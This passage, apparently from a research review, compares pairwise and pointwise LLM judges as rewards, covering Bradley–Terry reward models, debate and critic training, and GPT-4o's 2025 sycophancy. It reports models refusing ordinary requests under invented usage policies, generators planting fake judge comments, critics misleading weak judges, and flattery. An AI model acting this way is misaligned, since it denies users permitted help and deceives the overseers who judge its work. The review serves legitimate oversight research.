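The differences are small, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points. An example from another category, such as a mathematics answer shown before a safety question, worked as well as a good answer from the same category, so the judge probably wasn't learning what a good answer of that kind contains. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each answer, accuracy rose to 81.5% without any example and 81.7% with a bad one. The examples seem to have slightly reduced the noise in the judge's scores, but averaging reduces it much more.

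A one-sentence instruction about what to look for, such as whether the mathematical steps are valid, was more useful. It raised accuracy to 74.7% with a single score and still added two points when scores were averaged. For the clarithromycin reply, telling the judge to check for drug interactions would probably help more than showing it a well-scored answer about something else. These examples did no harm, unlike the made-up earlier scores that made Kapetanovic and colleagues' judges harsher.

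### Who picks the alternative

A developer who wants a reply approved has a reason to show it beside a bad one. Suppose 20% of a model's samples repeat a flaw in the reply. If an evaluator picks one sample at random, it will be free of the flaw 80% of the time. But a developer who draws ten samples has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one with the flaw, and could show the overseer that one.

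Selection can also help the overseer. If the model repeats the flaw in 80% of its samples, a critic who draws ten will find at least one without it 89% of the time. This favours letting a critic choose the alternative, though the critic could also pick one whose irrelevant strengths make a sound reply look inadequate. Both calculations assume that each sample repeats the flaw independently, which isn't true when the model always omits a particular warning.

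The overseer could choose the alternative herself, for example by asking for a reply that lists drug interactions. She would probably think to ask for this only if she already suspected that the original reply had left one out. She might also keep asking for new samples until one supported her first impression. Drawing the alternative at random avoids this, but the new reply may have the same flaw as the original.

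A weak alternative can make a flawed reply look good even if it doesn't share the flaw. Suppose half of all replies are flawed, and that sound replies beat a weak alternative 98% of the time while flawed ones beat it 95% of the time. A win then raises the probability that the reply is sound from 50% to only 51%. If sound replies beat a better alternative 60% of the time and flawed ones 20%, a win raises that probability to 75%. An overseer who gives both wins equal weight will approve too many flawed replies.

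Research on decoys tests a related effect with three options. Suppose one reply is more complete and another is clearer. Adding a decoy, a third reply that resembles the complete one but is worse in every way, can make people more likely to choose the complete one, even though it shouldn't affect the choice between the first two. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that in earlier studies of people, the effect could vanish or even reverse depending on exactly how the decoy compared with the other options.

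The same paper reports an attraction effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates. When the candidates' qualifications were given as numbers, the effect was strongest if the decoy was worse than the favoured candidate in every respect. The effect also varied between jobs, and GPT-4 showed no sign of it in the first test with mechanical engineers.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found no attraction effect when Jev, an AI system that chooses from a list of options, sorted customers' messages by topic. A decoy that resembled a wrong answer didn't make that answer more attractive. Adding an option did change Jev's top choice, usually in 5% to 6% of cases, but in 15% when the new option paraphrased an existing wrong one. Both papers tested AI systems on choosing between options, so neither shows whether a decoy would make an overseer more likely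 to miss a flaw.

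## Whether comparison holds up as a training reward

A way of judging that works on a fixed set of answers can fail as a training reward, because the model adapts to thousands of the overseer's verdicts. If she slightly prefers confident answers, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the judge or reward model instead of doing the task better.

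### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score, r, and predicts from the difference how often people will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The model closely resembles Thurstone's law, with a logistic curve in place of the bell curve. To fit a reward model, developers take pairs in which someone has chosen an answer, and adjust the scores to minimise this loss:

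loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is one point ahead, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it is one point behind, the loss rises to 1.31. Fitting therefore raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and changes them most when the rejected answer scores higher.

The reward model's prediction of which reply people will prefer depends only on the gap between the two scores. If it gives 3 to one reply about clarithromycin and 2 to another, it predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time, and scores of −1 and −2 would give the same prediction. The reward model therefore can't learn that both replies are unacceptable from any number of comparisons between replies to that question. A developer can't solve this by making zero the pass mark. If people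 only ever compared replies to the same question, adding ten points to every reply about antibiotics and taking ten from every reply about tax would leave all the predictions unchanged.

Training often doesn't need the missing information. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to one request. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the spread of the group's rewards, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore changes nothing.

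When every reply in a group is bad, comparison can provide a training signal where separate grading provides none, but the signal may come from a distractor feature. Suppose the model writes eight replies and all of them omit simvastatin. A pointwise judge that gives every reply 5 out of 10 provides no signal, because no reply is above average. A pairwise judge that ranks them by the clarity of their dosing schedules puts the top reply about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. GRPO then pushes the model towards that reply as hard as if the judge had ranked the replies by safety.

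### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

Researchers had trouble comparing ratings with preferences because public datasets rarely had both for the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both from human annotators. Each annotator saw a request with two responses, rated each response on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, and then said which was better and by how much. After cleaning, the dataset had 7,118 pairs.

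The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the reward model should score the better one higher.

| Labels used | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

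Ratings and preferences did about equally well, as long as the loss gave more weight to strong preferences than to slight ones. Wang and colleagues combined them because each contained information the other lacked. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Ratings, unlike preferences, give some indication of how good a response is on its own.

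*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that developers can derive preferences from separate grades but not the reverse. That is true in principle, but the 45.5% figure suggests that coarse grades lose many preferences. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that reward models trained on preferences derived from ratings were worse than those trained on preferences collected directly.

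The experiment doesn't test the effect of seeing an alternative, because annotators had both responses in front of them when they rated each one. It does bear on how a reward model should use what people tell it. Some of the reward models read both responses together and then picked one, and the best of these scored only 90.0. The more accurate models learned from comparisons but scored each answer alone. (The training set was small, and Wang and colleagues caution that other data could lead to different conclusions.)

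Annotators could also say that neither response was valid, which a forced choice doesn't allow. However, the researchers excluded those labels, and the Bradley–Terry loss can't use them. Their best preference-trained model gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which mean little except when compared with scores for other answers to the same request. The rating-trained model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings for discarding answers below a fixed standard. RewardBench doesn't measure this advantage because it tests only how answers rank against each other.

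### Other ways to use a comparison

A reward model can learn to rank answers without the Bradley–Terry equation. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that choosing the best of several answers requires only the right ranking, so any transformation of the scores that preserves the ranking works equally well. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict from one answer whether it had won its comparison. Across more than 12,000 runs, they used the resulting scores to pick the best of 500 sampled answers. The classifiers generally outperformed Bradley–Terry models, which did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

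A stronger reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, and the researchers added errors that were more likely when two answers were close in quality. Real overseers also have consistent biases, such as favouring a confident tone, and a classifier would presumably learn those too. The classifier also doesn't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms, since one answer in every pair counts as the winner even if both are bad.

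Sun and colleagues also compared answers to different requests. This improved the reward models, especially when the two answers to a single request were very similar. These comparisons put the scores for different requests on a common scale, so a reward model could learn that a model's replies about drugs are generally worse than its replies about tax, but not whether either are good enough.

Finer labels help as well. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, replace the choice between two answers with a number Z from 0 to 1, where 1 means that A is clearly better and 0.5 is a tie:

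loss = −Z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

When Z is 0.5, the loss is lowest if the two scores are equal, so ties still contribute to training by moving the scores closer together. A small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two possible labels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A small Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with three labels and did not improve further with five. A reward model simulated the labels here too.

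The evidence on how many ties to include is weaker. Making a quarter of the training pairs ties raised Gemma's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and left Llama's almost unchanged, while making half of them ties slightly lowered both. When every pair was a tie, both models did no better than chance, because a reward model can fit that data by giving every answer the same score.

Developers discard much of this detail. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, says that almost everyone reduces preferences to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Liu and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, whose developers collected four strengths of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest. Even the full labels would have compared the answers only with each other.

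### Pairwise, pointwise and rubric rewards

Many developers now have an LLM judge apply a rubric, a list of criteria written for the request. A rubric for the antibiotic question might have one criterion for giving the right dose and another for warning about drug interactions. A rubric can supply the missing standard, because a reply can fail a criterion even if the other replies are worse. But yes-or-no criteria produce many tied scores. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) breaks the ties by replacing each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false".

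*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rubrics with comparison. Its judge compares every pair of eight answers on every criterion. With four criteria, that takes 112 comparisons, while grading each answer separately would take 32 grades. The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the eight answers and less to criteria that duplicate one another. It then rewards answers for being close to the best results in the group and far from the worst.

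The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with several existing ones. The table gives the best result among existing methods of each kind on each of four benchmarks of open-ended answers.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 68.2 | 33.5 | 61.1 | 62.0 |
| Pairwise | 83.6 | 40.9 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| MatrixReward | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 |

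Pairwise rewards led to higher scores than pointwise ones, and the comparisons themselves seem to be the reason. When Shen and colleagues replaced the comparisons in their method with separate grades, the average score fell from 63.0 to 57.9. But nearly all of the advantage is on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where the judge also compares two answers. On the other two benchmarks, the best pairwise method beat the best pointwise one by about a point. The same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was also the judge in both training and the benchmarks. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons are an efficient way to train a model to score well with that judge, but it can't show whether the answers had fewer flaws.

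Mathematics problems allow that check, because researchers know the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed an LLM judge two solutions by the same model and rewarded whichever one the judge picked. They hoped that a correct solution would make an incorrect one less convincing. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge graded one solution at a time. The comparisons were efficient at training the model to produce what the judge liked, but they didn't help the judge recognise correct solutions.

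This was a preliminary run, and the researchers didn't examine the solutions in detail. A plausible explanation is that both solutions came from a model that was learning the same tricks, so the judge often saw two solutions with the same error and had to reward one of them. Comparing each solution with a trusted reference answer would avoid this problem, but developers who had such an answer for every question would have little need for the judge.

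Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute as the number of answers grows. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests a method that needs fewer comparisons, picking one of the model's answers at random and comparing the rest with it. This is the fixed baseline on a smaller scale, and it has the same weakness if the chosen answer is unusually good or bad.

### A refusal that beats real answers

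A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work as a training reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the authority on quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. After this training, the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar extent.

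The researchers then used the judges to train other models. With judges that didn't reason, the reward kept rising while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the answers eventually fell, as usually happens in reward hacking. With reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores became very high, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a small Llama model had learned to refuse requests. It claimed that each request broke a usage policy, invented a policy to fit the request, and then added an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate.

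The trick also worked on a judge that could see a proper answer. Arena-Hard normally uses GPT-4.1 to compare each answer with a baseline answer, here from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama model won about 90% of these comparisons on creative writing requests. Seeing normal text alongside a manipulative answer evidently wasn't enough to protect the judge, although it ought to make the manipulation stand out.

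Most of the training used pointwise scores. When Liu and colleagues trained with pairwise judges instead, reasoning judges again produced much higher scores, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters outperformed several leading models on creative writing and difficult requests. Such a small model seems unlikely to have done so by writing better answers.

### Training against a critic

The main experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives the judge an objection to the answer instead of a second answer. A generator writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic then argues that it is wrong. A judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes accept the solution, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, so a higher reward for one always means a lower reward for the other.

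One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the generator and the critic and learns from both roles. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about two-thirds of the problems on its own and stays fixed during training. This setup imitates a future in which developers use an older model to oversee a newer one. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the generator directly for answering correctly.

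| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The two-point difference is small, and the researchers acknowledge that they overestimate its certainty by treating several attempts at one problem as independent.

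The results after the peak matter more. Without the critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The generator had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and grew more superficial. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer and the fake judge comments didn't appear. This makes training with the critic much safer for a developer without an answer key, who can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

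Slower learning could account for some of this stability, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the runs with a critic and used only half of each batch to train the generator. But the model seems to have settled, not just learned more slowly. Accuracy in those runs levelled off about 40% of the way through, and from then on neither the generator nor the critic made consistent progress against earlier versions of the other.

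The same paper gives a reason to expect reward hacking to spread. When the researchers used a fifth of the problems for training, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. A trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others, whereas a mathematical method may suit only some problems. A few exploitable questions in a large training set could therefore affect a model's answers to many others.

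Training through competition also taught the generator to ignore the researchers' instructions to give wrong answers, with or without a critic. This is a mild test, since a model with a hidden goal of its own might be harder to correct.

### Critics that learn to win

The critic has the same incentive as the generator to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, its objections grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because long arguments swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless developers add a restriction like this. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

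Even with the limit, critics didn't become honest. Under the usual instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when it mixed real objections with complaints about the wording of the problem. Training rewarded the critic only for defeating the generator, and this affected its behavior more than the instructions did.

The researchers also used the correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned fairly well to say whether a solution was right when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge. Knowing whether a solution is right and getting a weak judge to accept the truth seem to be separate skills. Persuasion may be hard to learn because the judge changes its verdict too rarely or too unpredictably.

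Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point out that the study used easier problems, which the model had almost mastered at the start, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Harder problems may give a critic more real mistakes to find.

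A generator can improve while its judge gets worse. If harsh criticism lowers the rewards for both right and wrong solutions, right ones can still earn slightly more, and a method like GRPO needs only that difference to train the generator. A developer who only wanted a better generator might accept this, but the same judge and critic couldn't be used to approve individual answers because they would reject too many correct ones.

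Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues (2026) approximated training by selecting the best of many samples. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that optimising it added little. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than none. If a fixed critic were enough, developers could avoid teaching it to mislead the judge.

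The study of weak judges and stronger models by Elasky and colleagues doesn't settle whether comparison holds up as a training reward, because they tested the verdicts that training would use but didn't train a model on them. Their result is still encouraging, since the successful critics mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for flawed work instead of only withholding a reward. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June 2026 update that added mathematics problems, reports that debate helps when the judge is above some minimum level of ability.

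The two studies also help explain when a rebuttal is useful. Like Elasky and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their normal judge. But when they stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, a critic that bluffed could easily sway it. Letting the generator reply then kept the judge's verdicts more accurate, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no rebuttal. An untrained critic may not bluff often enough for a rebuttal to matter.

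### What users preferred in April 2025

Training on mathematics does not cover flaws that people like. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

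The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users give to one answer at a time instead of comparing answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The episode is therefore evidence about rewarding approval, but it doesn't show whether pairwise rewards are worse than pointwise ones.

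Before a release, OpenAI tests a new model with a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. These tests suggested that people liked the update. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, though none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

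Showing a second answer can't help much with sycophancy. A user who sees a flattering reply beside a frank one may notice the difference and still choose the flattering one. She also can't see what the model would have told someone who disagreed with her, and finding that out takes a consistency check. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

A user choosing between two replies also can't yet know which one she will later be glad she followed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, which blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.
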